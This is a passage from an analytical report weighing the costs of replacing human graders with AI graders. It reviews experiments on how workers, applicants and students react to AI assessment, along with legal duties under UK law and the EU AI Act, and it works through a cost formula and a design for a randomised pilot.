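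| Abel and colleagues | Fundraising messages | About 5 minutes, and a second task a week later | Nothing, or up to $11 | None on the main task | 12–14% less writing time among the less committed |
| Tong and colleagues | Debt collection calls | One month | Advice on the job | Daily | 12.9% gain from the feedback, 5.4% loss from the label |
| Dong and colleagues | Making a tool in a game | Three 10-minute rounds | Up to $1.50 in bonuses | After each round | About 40% lower bonuses, no detected loss of motivation |

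Much of the disagreement disappears once the effect of disclosing the AI is separated from the effect of its feedback. The call-centre employees improved because they received advice they could use the next day. The caption writers and volunteers received no such advice, so they could react only to the label. The label reduced performance in the call centre too, so a company whose AI gave feedback no better than a manager's would have seen performance fall.

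The type of work probably matters as well. A caller can see whether a suggested phrase persuades people to pay, and a pickaxe is either finished or not. People have more reason to doubt an AI's judgment of whether a caption is interesting or an appeal is moving. This is a guess based on four experiments that also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested it by giving the same workers both kinds of task.

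Only the food-bank experiment varied pay, and the bonus didn't remove the gap. Commitment to the cause mattered more than pay. A charity with devoted staff may therefore lose little effort by using an AI grader, while a firm whose workers are there only for the money could lose more. But the stakes were low in three of the four experiments, and someone whose job depends on the grade has a strong reason to take it seriously even if an AI gave it.

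The studies also use different measures. Shorter writing time can mean less effort or more pasting, and in the caption experiment it mostly meant more pasting. Money collected on debts is a better measure because it shows what the employer gained.

### What happens after years of AI grading

None of these experiments lasted longer than a month, and none of the call-centre employees had received AI feedback before. The results therefore cover first reactions, which could weaken or strengthen as AI grading becomes routine.

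Neither the call-centre study nor the food-bank experiment establishes that people get used to being assessed by AI. In the call centre, telling employees that their feedback came from AI clearly reduced collections among those who had been there for up to three months, but had no clear effect on collections among those who had been there longer. The longer-serving employees had more experience of the company but no more experience of AI feedback, and none had been there for more than seven months. In the food-bank experiment, volunteers who often used AI had more confidence in the AI grader than other volunteers did, but they didn't put in more effort for it.

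The volunteers' doubts lasted for at least a week. Abel and colleagues invited them back, told them whether their message had scored above or below the median, and asked them to write a campaign slogan. Even volunteers who heard they had scored above the median considered the AI less fair and less effective than human graders. Among those who heard they had scored below it and had no bonus, volunteers graded by the AI spent about 20% less time on the slogan than those graded by people, although that estimate was imprecise.

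Over several years, workers would also learn what their grader rewards. The caption writers had to guess, because they never saw a grade while they were working. With daily grades, they might have discovered that longer captions scored higher and written every one close to the 400-character limit. It also isn't known whether the AI would still have had useful advice for the call-centre employees a year later, since they had stopped making many of their early mistakes within a month.

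Nobody in the call-centre experiment left during the month, but over several years the people who most dislike AI grading might find other jobs. The remaining staff would then seem more content with it, even if none of them had changed their minds, and the employer would have paid to recruit and train replacements.

The Brazilian school trial lasted for most of a school year, and students with only automated grades wrote about as many practice essays as those who also had human graders. That is mildly reassuring, but the students were still writing for human readers, because people would mark the exam they were preparing for. A comparable test at work would randomly assign whole departments to human or AI grading for several years, record who left, and have the work judged by people who didn't know which departments had AI grading.

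## How applicants, students and displaced graders respond, and what the law asks

When people learn that an AI will grade them, they may change how much effort they make. They may also describe themselves differently, decide not to apply, or refuse to accept the result. The sixth premise in the case for replacement, that the people graded do the same work as before, doesn't cover the last three responses.

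### How applicants describe themselves to an AI

In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people who expect an AI assessor present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers told some of them that an AI would assess them and the others that a person would. On a 7-point scale, those expecting an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00, compared with 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20, against 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor would value analysis over intuition.

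The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. In another study, 1,789 people competed for places in a research pool by ranking eight of their own traits, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if a person put them all first, 26 if they came last, and 18 for an even mix. The median was 18 for people expecting a human assessor and 16 for those expecting an algorithm. The shift was small, but the researchers found it repeatedly.

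People also adjust their answers for a human assessor, though by less. Goergen and colleagues asked some people to describe themselves with no mention of an assessment. Their analytical ratings averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting an AI. If the unassessed answers are honest, expecting an AI rather than a human more than doubled the exaggeration, from 0.18 points to 0.43.

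### What the 27% figure means

Goergen and colleagues also estimated how this could change who gets a job. They imagined an employer that accepts only people who rate themselves above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking. Twenty-seven percent of participants would get the job if an AI assessed them but not if a person did. Other thresholds gave similar patterns.

Nobody hired or rejected these people. The 27% comes from applying an invented rule to their ratings of a single trait, and few employers choose staff that way. The net increase in the number selected may also be smaller, because some people may have passed only with a human assessor.

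Part of the 27% probably reflects people answering the same questions differently on different days. About 390 people faced one kind of assessor in a first survey and the other kind at least four days later. Their ratings averaged 0.48 points higher with the AI, but the reported statistics imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much variation, some people would have crossed the threshold even if the assessor had stayed the same.

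That variation still matters to an employer because it can change how applicants rank. When some people exaggerate how analytical they are more than others do, the employer may end up choosing those who most want to please an AI instead of the most analytical. In a sample representative of the US population, the effect was stronger among younger people, which could put older applicants at a disadvantage.

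### Why telling applicants more may not help

People's beliefs about AI seem to cause the shift. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to consider that they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at, the participants ranked their traits much as they would for a human assessor. In another study, they told participants it was a mistake to think an algorithm couldn't process emotions and intuition, and those participants presented themselves as more intuitive than people expecting a human assessor did.

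Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse is a professor, advises employers to be open about the criteria their AI uses and to audit it for changes in applicants' behaviour. Openness is fairer to applicants, who otherwise have to guess. But applicants who know the criteria can adjust their answers to fit them, so openness may replace one distortion with another. Employers can reduce this problem by asking applicants to do a sample of the work, which is harder to exaggerate than a self-description.

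Having a human make the final decision after an AI assessment helps only partly. In one study, the median trait score under this arrangement was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

### People who never apply

An AI assessor can also discourage people from applying. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) measured this with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom. The "job" was adding two-digit numbers. Each person wrote a short application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done.

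Participants then chose between receiving £4 and applying, which paid £16 if their application ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise. Applying therefore paid more on average for anyone whose chance of ranking first was above 25%, the chance each person would have among four equally good candidates.

Everyone made this decision four times, once for each way of choosing the winner:

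| Who scores the applications | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who has seen GPT-4o's scores | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing a person's scores | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

When GPT-4o decided alone, applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. For women and men combined, they still fell by 2.8 points when GPT-4o decided with a person's advice. When a person decided with GPT-4o's advice, they fell by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. Applicants seem to care who makes the decision, and a human adviser doesn't fully reassure them.

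The difference between women and men is less certain than the decline itself. The percentages correspond to 27 fewer women and 19 fewer men, a gap of eight people. Competitiveness made a clearer difference. Irlenbusch and colleagues measured it by letting people choose between fixed pay for each correct sum and a contest that paid the best of four people four times as much and the rest nothing. Among those who avoided the contest, the application rate fell by a little over 4 percentage points for both sexes when GPT-4o alone decided. Competitive men applied at about the same rate whoever was deciding.

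People who stayed away were not necessarily weak candidates. The researchers had every application scored, including those of people who chose not to apply. GPT-4o rated women who avoided the contest highest of any group, yet only 19% of them applied when it was the sole judge.

An employer can't tell how AI assessment affects who applies by comparing grading prices. Suppose 500 women and 500 men would apply for a job with a human assessor. If applications fell in the same proportions as in the experiment, about 69 of the women and 48 of the men would not apply if the assessor were an AI. The employer would have about 12% fewer applications to grade, so the loss of candidates would look like an extra saving. It would have to advertise similar jobs with different assessors and count the applications to find out how many people stayed away.

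The same proportions may not hold for real jobs. Participants saw all four arrangements, which made the differences easy to notice, and £16 is a small prize compared with a salary. The effect can even reverse. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite Avery and colleagues' 2024 field study of hiring in the technology industry, in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of top applicants who were women. Those women expected an AI to be less prejudiced than a person. An employer with a reputation for bias might therefore gain applicants by using an AI grader.

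### What students object to

Students have less choice, because they can't easily withdraw from a course when the university changes how it marks. Their main response is distrust. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, cites studies in South Africa and South Korea that found students often distrust AI as a grader. He also cites research suggesting that many students consider AI tools unreliable, although nearly all use them, and that students may miss a personal touch in AI feedback.

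Some students also feel that they are paying for something they don't receive. University of Auckland staff report hearing this complaint about courses where AI does the marking, according to the Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026). The union was negotiating over AI at the time, so it had a reason to pass on students' objections, but the complaint is understandable. In Copeland's example, a lecturer who reads fifty 1,500-word essays and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads and writes 85,000 words in total. The university sees this work as a cost to reduce, but it may be the most personal attention a student gets from the course.

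Surveys probably exaggerate how firmly students would reject AI marking in practice. In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), the higher education writer Jim Dickinson says students tend to oppose it vehemently when asked. He adds that survey questions rarely specify the kind of marking, whether a person takes part, or what else the university could do with the money. A student who dislikes AI marking in general might accept it for a practice essay that nobody would otherwise read.

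### Academic judgement in the UK

Dickinson mainly argues that AI marking could expose universities in England and Wales to complaints they can now dismiss. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles students' complaints once a university's own procedures are finished. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the OIA from considering any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement, so a student can't ask it to decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 58.

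The protection for academic judgement depends on expertise. The OIA defines such judgement as one on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". It can still examine the facts of a case and whether the process was fair. Dickinson argues that "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. If a language model decided the mark, there may be no expert opinion to protect.

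An OIA case summary published in July 2025 suggests how such a dispute might go. An MBA student claimed AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA decided it was reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI-detection tool's result. A university that officially uses AI to mark would have to answer such a complaint differently.

If the university lost the protection, the OIA would probably ask whether the process was fair. It still wouldn't mark essays itself, but it could recommend that a person mark the work again. The university would then pay for the human marking it had tried to avoid and for handling the complaint.

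### Whether a quick approval is enough

Universities usually reply that AI will only propose a mark, which an academic will check and sign off. That reply is convincing if the academic reads the work and forms an opinion of it, but much weaker if they only glance at the AI's mark.

Reading time gives a rough test of whether a lecturer has reviewed an AI mark. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,500-word essay once takes six minutes. If marking it by hand takes 15 minutes, reading it and simply approving the AI mark could save at most 60% of the time. A lecturer who approves 30 such essays in half an hour can't have read them, and the marking software may well have recorded the times. It is hard to see how those approvals could count as expert opinions on the essays.

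A lecturer who reads every essay may still defer to an AI's mark. Dickinson describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, in which 1,339 teachers in Greece received a piece of student work wrongly marked 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI left it 22% further from the correct mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too high, both groups corrected it equally well, so the teachers' deference to AI only disadvantaged students.

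Dickinson reports that a January 2026 working paper by Ofqual, England's exam regulator, recommends a safer arrangement in which the person and the AI mark the work separately, so the AI's mark can't influence the person's. This would make it easy to show that an academic had judged the work, but it would save no marking time. Ofqual also says there is "no efficiency gain" if a person properly reviews every response.

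In some subjects, graders can check every answer and still save time. The Brussels mathematics graders did this and saved about 23% of their time, because confirming a step in a calculation can be quicker than working out the marks from scratch, though they too may have relied on the model's scores. In subjects like history, where the mark depends on an overall view of the essay, a university will find it harder to save much time and still claim that an academic made the judgement.

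### More than 200 raters dismissed at GlobalLogic

Graders can lose work to AI, although it isn't always clear that AI is the reason. In August 2025, more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning. They had rated, rewritten and tested answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and from AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results. Most worked for GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, or for its subcontractors. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises the story, which WIRED broke.

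Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, and GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them. They had to hold a master's degree or a PhD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, and they included writers and teachers.

Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train an AI system to rate answers automatically, which would be the same method Texas uses for its scoring engine. Some raters feared they were training their own replacement, but according to Tom's Hardware, it wasn't clear whether the automatic rater was ready to take over.

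There are at least two other explanations. GlobalLogic told one worker, Andrew Lauzon, that the reason was a "ramp-down" of the project. Many workers believed the company was punishing them for complaining about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Workers had tried to form a union earlier in the year and alleged that the company suppressed their efforts. At least two filed complaints of retaliation with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise.

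The dispute began months before the dismissals. In February, Fortune (2025) reported on a complaint over a new GlobalLogic policy on "social spaces". A team leader named Levario said the company introduced the policy after he circulated a union survey about pay and benefits.

Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. Google also said that it audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic had not commented when Goreja's article appeared.

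The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that AI had already replaced human raters. Stronger evidence would be a fall in the total number of human ratings Google bought while the automatic rater's share rose. The pay gap also shows that a company can cut its grading costs by about a third without AI by hiring people through a subcontractor.

### New Zealand's plan for AI marking

New Zealand has had a more public argument about replacing human graders. In August 2025, the education minister, Erica Stanford, said AI would be crucial to replacing the NCEA, the country's main school qualification. RNZ's *Government should match enthusiasm for AI with investment in teachers* (2025) reported her saying that, without AI, the new system would probably be impossible unless the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) received "a massive injection" of money. She also expected AI to reduce teachers'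 workloads. Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025) reported that NZQA was confident AI could mark almost all assessments by 2028.

The government can cite results from one test, NZQA's literacy writing assessment, which AI has helped mark since 2025. Along with other improvements, this returned results to schools 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner than in 2024, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*. Students who fail can resit a couple of months later, so earlier results give them more time to prepare.

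RNZ (2025) reported that NZQA would also have people check at least 20,000 items near the boundary between pass and fail, where a mistake would matter most, and that the human marks would override the AI's. A review that NZQA commissioned from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research found that 84.5% of the AI's total scores in a 2026 assessment were within one point of the human score. It also found that the AI scored students equitably across gender, ethnicity and socio-economic indicators.

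Chris Abercrombie, president of the secondary teachers' union, the Post Primary Teachers' Association (PPTA), says AI must support teachers' professional judgement and not replace it (Cunningham, 2025, *Educators concerned as Govt u-turns on AI*). He wants schools to disclose their use of AI to students, and says some young people don't want a machine to mark their work. The PPTA says one of its committees has raised concerns about bias, transparency and cultural context.

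The PPTA has also asked how AI could assess a film or a drama performance, and whether teachers would have to avoid setting such work. If schools choose tasks because an AI can mark them, students may learn different things, even if every mark is accurate. A price comparison would miss this drawback, and the good results on the writing test don't rule it out.

Official advice has added to the confusion. In 2024 the education ministry warned teachers against using AI to mark, but in October 2025 it told them AI could help them mark more efficiently. It still discouraged them from using AI for internal NCEA assessments or any marking that counts towards a final result. Abercrombie said this conflicted with Stanford's suggestion that AI could mark all internal and external assessments by 2030.

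The two sides disagree more about the goal than about the next step. In *Embracing AI in student assessments*, NZQA promises to extend AI marking only where it is at least as good as human marking, and says AI will not replace subject specialists. Claire Amos of the Auckland Secondary Principals' Association called it "dangerous" to think of using AI to mark most student work, but suggested using it for moderation, which checks that teachers apply the same standard.

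### Whether there will be enough people to check the AI

If institutions stop employing human graders, they may eventually run short of experts who can validate an AI grader.

New Zealand has some protection against this because its markers are practising teachers, as an NZQA official told the NZ Herald. They still know their subject and students' work when an AI takes over the marking, but they may lose practice in applying a national standard, which is different from judging their own classes.

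The risk is greater where grading is a separate job. A dismissed GlobalLogic rater still has a PhD, but may have found other work by the time Google needs a new set of reference grades. A company can advertise for other people with PhDs, but they would have to learn the rating rules from the beginning. There is still some demand for such people. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI, another AI company, cut more than 500 people from its data annotation team in September 2025, about a third of the team, but said it was moving towards more specialist trainers.

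A shortage of experts could take years to appear. Suppose an exam board employs 1,000 graders, and each year one in 20 becomes skilled enough to set reference grades and then does so for ten years. That supplies 50 new experts a year and maintains a total of 500. If the board cuts its graders to 300, it will gain only 15 new experts a year, and the total will eventually fall to 150. But it will still have 465 at the end of the first year, so the shortage won't affect its early checks of the AI grader.

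Even 150 experts may be plenty, since an exam board that needs 1,225 reference grades could get them from ten experts in a few days. Shortages are more of a danger in small subjects and minority languages, where a board may have only a handful of experts to begin with. To protect itself, the board could pay some people to keep grading from scratch every year, and should then count their wages in the cost of AI grading.

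### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the strictest duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists these uses in education and training:

- deciding who gains admission to a school or course
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result determines what they study next
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
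- watching for cheating during tests

In employment, the list covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. It also covers making decisions about promotion, dismissal and other terms of work, allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance.

An AI that grades exams or ranks job applicants will therefore usually be high-risk. The exception is software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, or that checks finished human work without replacing it, as long as it doesn't profile people. The Act gives the example of a program that looks for departures from a teacher's usual grading pattern. The list doesn't cover the automatic raters that the GlobalLogic workers feared, because software that rates a chatbot's answers doesn't assess students or workers.

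The company that supplies a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, document how the system works, and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it and override its results. A university or employer that adapts a general chatbot to grade people can become the supplier under the law and take on these duties.

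Institutions that use a high-risk system have duties of their own:

- They must give the job of overseeing it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- They must monitor how it performs and keep its automatic records for at least six months.
- Employers must tell workers and their representatives before they start using it.
- Institutions must tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.
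- If a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the person can ask for an explanation of the part the AI played.

These duties add to the full cost of AI grading, and the documentation and testing burden small courses most. The Act requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output, though it doesn't require a person to regrade every piece of work. A lecturer who approves a mark every minute would struggle to maintain that awareness.

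The duty to tell people also makes the disclosure effect hard to avoid, because an employer can't hide the AI to keep applicants from adjusting their answers. Irlenbusch and colleagues' results suggest that human oversight won't fully reassure applicants either, particularly if the AI still makes the decision.

None of the duties for these uses apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed their start from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. A European exam board that dismisses its graders before then may have to rehire some of them to oversee the AI system.

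## A full cost comparison worked through

The six premises in the case for replacing human graders combine into one calculation. For *N* pieces of work, it compares two totals:

AI cost = *F* + *V* + *N* × (*a* + *r* × *h* + *e* × *L* + *w*)

human cost = *N* × *h*

As before, *a* is the fee for one AI grade, *h* is the cost of one human grade, *r* is the review share and *w* is the value lost per piece if people do worse work. Reviewers grade from scratch, so each review costs *h*. The other symbols are:

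- *F* is the cost of set-up alone.
- *V* is the cost of validation.
- *e* is the extra wrong-grade rate: the share of final grades that are wrong with AI, minus the share that are wrong with human graders.
- *L* is the average loss from one wrong grade.

Both *e* and *w* can be negative. RAND, an American research organisation, found that its best AI grader did as well as a small group of non-experts, and sometimes better, which would make *e* zero or negative. In the call centre, the AI's feedback raised collections, which would make *w* negative.

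The cost comparison has no separate symbol for consistency, because a more consistent grader is worth more only if it gives fewer wrong grades or costs less to validate.

### 10,000 essays

Suppose an exam board has 10,000 essays to grade. These inputs are assumptions:

- A human grade costs $3.
- An AI grade costs $0.01.
- People regrade 25% of the essays.
- Set-up and validation cost $8,000 together.

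The $3 matches an illustrative price in Gui (2026), *From Efficiency to Sufficiency*, for two human ratings and a decision when they differ. The $8,000 would cover three days of set-up at $480 a day, plus two experts, each paid $3 an essay, to grade the 1,091 essays needed for a 2-point margin of error.

| | AI grading | Human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up and validation | $8,000 | – |
| Model fees | $100 | – |
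| Human grading | $7,500 | $30,000 |
| Total before errors and behaviour | $15,600 | $30,000 |

The saving is $14,400, or 48%. The bare price gap, one cent against three dollars, suggests a saving of over 99%.

Reported and projected savings are closer to the lower figure. Fundação Lemann's *Artificial intelligence facilitates educational assessments* reports that AI marking cut the cost of a Brazilian reading-fluency test by about 48%, which matches the lower figure exactly only by coincidence. Cavanagh (2014) describes an estimate that machine scoring of essays in large tests could cost 20% to 50% as much as human scoring. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), a review of the main US national school test, projected that automated scoring would save $1.25 million a year. Moving to automated scoring and online testing would cost $2.5 million, which the savings would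 cover in two years.

Each increase of 10 percentage points in the review share reduces the saving by 10 points. Government Technology reported that software alone scored about 90% of essays in New Jersey's 2025 state tests. For the state's new tests in 2026, the contractor expected about 25% of answers to go to people, according to ClassCloud, a newsletter about AI in schools. In the worked case, raising the review share from 10% to 25% cuts the saving from 63% to 48%. With a 25% review share, the saving can't exceed 75%, regardless of the number of essays.

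The per-answer fee used to matter much more. In 2003 one company charged 85 cents per answer plus a set-up fee, according to Klein's *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers* (2008). At that price, the exam board in the worked case would save only 20%. The fee is now one cent, so removing it would save the board only another $100.

The exam board may be able to reduce the review share by spending more at the start. Gui compares two hypothetical AI graders. The first costs $0.01 per essay and sends 20% of essays to people for a quick check costing $0.50. The second costs $0.05 per essay but sends only 5%. Including checks, the first costs 11 cents per essay and the second 7.5 cents. But Gui assumes that the second needs 8,000 human-scored essays for training, while the first needs 2,000. At $3 per training essay, the second costs more overall for any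 job below about 514,000 essays. Nobody has established how much extra training data reduces the need for review, and a contract or regulation may fix the review share anyway.

### When errors or worse work cancel the saving

If *e* is 2 percentage points, AI grading produces 200 more wrong grades than human grading would. The $14,400 saving works out to $72 for each additional wrong grade. If the average wrong grade does more than $72 of harm, the exam board should keep its human graders.

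If *e* is zero, the saving disappears once each essay loses $1.44 in value. In the caption experiment, average grades fell by 4% at most. If a 4% lower grade means 4% less value, a piece worth $36 loses $1.44. Employers pay far more than $36 for many reports and sales letters, so a small drop in quality could cost them more than they save on grading.

Smaller losses can also add up. If the error rate rises by 2 percentage points, at $36 per error, and the value per essay also falls by 72 cents, the saving is gone.

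When human grading is expensive, AI grading can save money even if it makes more errors. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour to grade each comparison between pieces of work. An AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. Suppose an expert's grade costs $100 and people still review a quarter of the work. AI then saves about $75 per comparison, before the cost of set-up and validation. If the 5-point gap consisted entirely of extra errors, each one would have to cost about $1,500 to cancel that saving.

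### Practice feedback and a high-stakes test

The next table keeps the 10,000 essays, the $3 human grade and the one-cent fee, and changes the other inputs, which are also assumptions. Practice feedback needs little validation or review, while a high-stakes test needs separate checks for different groups of students.

| | Worked case | Practice feedback | High-stakes test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and validation | $8,000 | $2,000 | $16,000 |
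| Review share | 25% | 2% | 25% |
| AI cost before errors and behaviour | $15,600 | $2,700 | $23,600 |
| Saving | 48% | 91% | 21% |
| Saving per essay | $1.44 | $2.73 | $0.64 |
| Loss per wrong grade that cancels the saving, if *e* is 2 points | $72 | $136.50 | $32 |

For practice feedback, the result depends mainly on *w*. A wrong score on a draft might waste a few minutes of revision, so if each error did $1 of harm, even a 10-percentage-point increase in errors would cost only 10 cents per essay. But students write practice essays to learn, and *w* includes any learning lost. If a practice essay with human feedback produces $10 worth of learning, AI feedback comes out ahead unless students learn at least 27% less from it. The Brazilian trial found no such loss, although it was too imprecise to rule one out.

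For the high-stakes test, the cost of wrong grades decides the comparison. *Entry through the narrow door* (Machin, McNally and Ruiz-Valenzuela, 2020) shows how much one grade can matter. The researchers followed students who took GCSE English, an exam students in England sit at 16, in 2013. They compared students just above and just below the boundary for a grade C, which let them separate the effect of the grade from that of ability.

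Narrowly reaching a C made students about 4 percentage points less likely to have left education by 18 and 6 to 9 points more likely to start an upper-secondary qualification by 19. The researchers found no such effects at the boundaries for higher grades, so most wrong grades would do much less harm than one that moves a student below a C.

Suppose that missing out on an upper-secondary course costs a student $20,000 over a lifetime, a figure that is probably too low. Reducing the student's chance of starting one by 6.4 percentage points then costs $1,280 on average. If one wrong grade in ten pushes a student below the boundary and the others do no harm, *L* is $128. The saving of 64 cents per essay disappears when *e* reaches half a percentage point, or one extra wrong grade in 200 essays.

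An exam board with 10,000 essays can't afford to find out whether its AI grader is that accurate. To measure an error rate of about 15% to within half a percentage point, an expert would have to grade about 6,600 of the essays. That would cost nearly $20,000, three times what AI grading would save. With 500,000 essays, the expert would have to grade about 18,900 for the same precision, which would cost $57,000, compared with a saving of $1.1 million. AI grading is therefore easier to justify for a large high-stakes test than for a small one, even if the AI is equally accurate on both.

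The $128 doesn't include the gains of students who wrongly get a C. If those gains were counted against the other students' losses, *L* would be close to zero, and random grading at the boundary would look harmless. Few people would accept random grading in an exam, because its purpose is to tell these students apart.

*L* also depends on whose losses count. Schools paid about £40 for each GCSE re-mark in 2013, and about one appeal in six changed a grade, so each wrong grade cost about £240 to find. An exam board that ignored both this cost and the harm to students could set *L* near zero and conclude that almost any AI grader was worth buying.

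Gui's approach prevents this. AI graders must first meet minimum standards of validity, reliability and fairness, and cost decides only between those that pass. This is a better rule for high-stakes tests, where an exam board could otherwise justify an inaccurate grader by choosing a convenient *L*. Somebody still has to set the minimum standards, and can use the calculation above as a guide to how strict they should be.

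### When the alternative is no grade

Sometimes nobody would have paid for human grading. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, gives the example of a teacher with six classes of 25 students. At 20 minutes per essay, one assignment takes 50 hours to grade, so teachers set less writing.

Ten more assignments a year would take the teacher 500 hours to grade, which costs $20,000 at $40 an hour. If an AI grader marked those 1,500 essays instead, set-up would cost $500 and fees would cost $15. The teacher would still check 5% of the essays, which would take 25 hours and cost $1,000. The total would be $1,515, or about $1 per essay.

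The school has spent $1,515 that it would otherwise have kept. It has not saved $18,485, because it would never have spent the $20,000. Texas's forecast saving raises a similar problem, because the state calculated it against a hypothetical cost of human scoring.

The comparison with human cost therefore drops out. AI grading pays if

*b* > (*F* + *V*)/*N* + *a* + *r* × *h* + *E* × *L*

where *b* is the value of a graded essay compared with no grade, and *E* is the share of grades that are wrong. *E* replaces *e* because there are no human errors to subtract. If 10% of the grades are wrong and each does $1 of harm, a graded essay has to be worth more than about $1.11.

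*Blissful Ignorance?* (Bandiera, Larcinese and Rasul, 2014) uses differences between departments at a British university to compare students who received feedback on past exams with students who didn't. Feedback raised later test scores by 13% of a standard deviation. An AI grader's feedback may help less than a teacher's, but it could still be better than none.

The cost per essay also depends on how much the school uses the tool, because low use spreads the set-up cost over fewer essays. Mathematica's *Teaching and Learning Writing with Ecree* found that an automated feedback tool probably improved students' writing, especially for weaker writers, but that teachers used it less than intended. Similarly, Matta's *Cost analysis and cost-effectiveness of hand-scored and automated approaches to writing screening* found that, in tests that identify children who need help with writing, the advantage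 of automated scoring grew with the number of classrooms, students and tests.

### What earlier feedback is worth

The formula so far leaves out the value of AI's speed. If receiving a grade earlier is worth *s* per piece, the AI cost falls by *N* × *s*. In the worked case, valuing earlier grades at 20 cents per essay would raise the saving from $14,400 to $16,400.

*s* is often close to zero. *ManyClasses 1* compared immediate feedback with feedback delayed by a few days in 38 college classes. The average difference in learning was 0.002 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Timing can matter more close to an exam. Fischer and Wagner (2018), in *Effects of Timing and Reference Frame of Feedback*, told secondary school students how they had ranked in earlier maths exams. This improved their final exam grades if they heard one to three days beforehand, but not if they heard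 immediately before.

An organisation should set *s* to zero if people must approve each grade and students wait as long as they did before. If it measures *w* by how much students learn, *w* already includes any learning due to faster feedback, so the organisation should not count that learning again in *s*.

### A pilot that randomises the grader

Invoices show *a*, and most organisations can estimate *h*. Few measure *e*, *L* or *w*. Even the cost of review can be uncertain, because programs often record how many pieces people checked but not how long each check took. A pilot could measure most of these inputs as follows:

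1. Randomly assign people to a human grader or an AI grader, and tell them truthfully which one they have. If they are likely to talk to each other, assign whole classes or teams.
2. Take a random sample of work from both groups. Have at least two experts grade it without knowing which group it came from.
3. Compare the experts' grades for the two groups. The difference, converted into money, gives *w*.
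4. Grade the whole sample with both the AI system, including its usual human review, and the ordinary graders. Compare both sets of grades with the experts' to estimate *e*.
5. Record the hours that people spend on set-up, review and complaints.
6. Count everyone who withdraws or submits nothing, so that missing work doesn't look like a saving.

The food-bank experiment is a good model for the third step because outside raters judged the messages, and Abel and colleagues adjusted for how strictly each rater scored. A charity could go further by sending out the messages and measuring how much money they raise. Then it wouldn't have to guess what a rating point is worth.

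The pilot should also test the reviewers. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. An organisation can therefore pay to have 25% of grades reviewed and still miss errors. In the Greek experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), teachers corrected deliberately wrong marks. An organisation could run a small version by planting wrong grades among those awaiting review and counting how many the reviewers correct.

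A short pilot can't measure *L*, since the consequences of a wrong grade may take years to appear. Machin and colleagues followed students for three years. The practical alternative is to calculate the loss that would cancel the saving ($72 in the worked case) and judge whether the real loss is likely to be higher.

Measuring *w* precisely can cost more than AI grading saves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a pilot needs about 390 people in each group. If two experts each grade one essay per person at $3 per grade, that costs about $4,700, a third of the $14,400 saving in the worked case. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group and costs $18,800, which is more than the entire saving.

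Smaller organisations would do better to share a pilot or rely on one from a similar setting. Governments may be willing to pay for large pilots. According to J-PAL, the chance to test the essay platform rigorously helped persuade the government of Espírito Santo to try it. Gui recommends reporting hours, review shares and the number of pieces graded, as well as dollars, so that organisations with different wages and volumes can redo the calculation.
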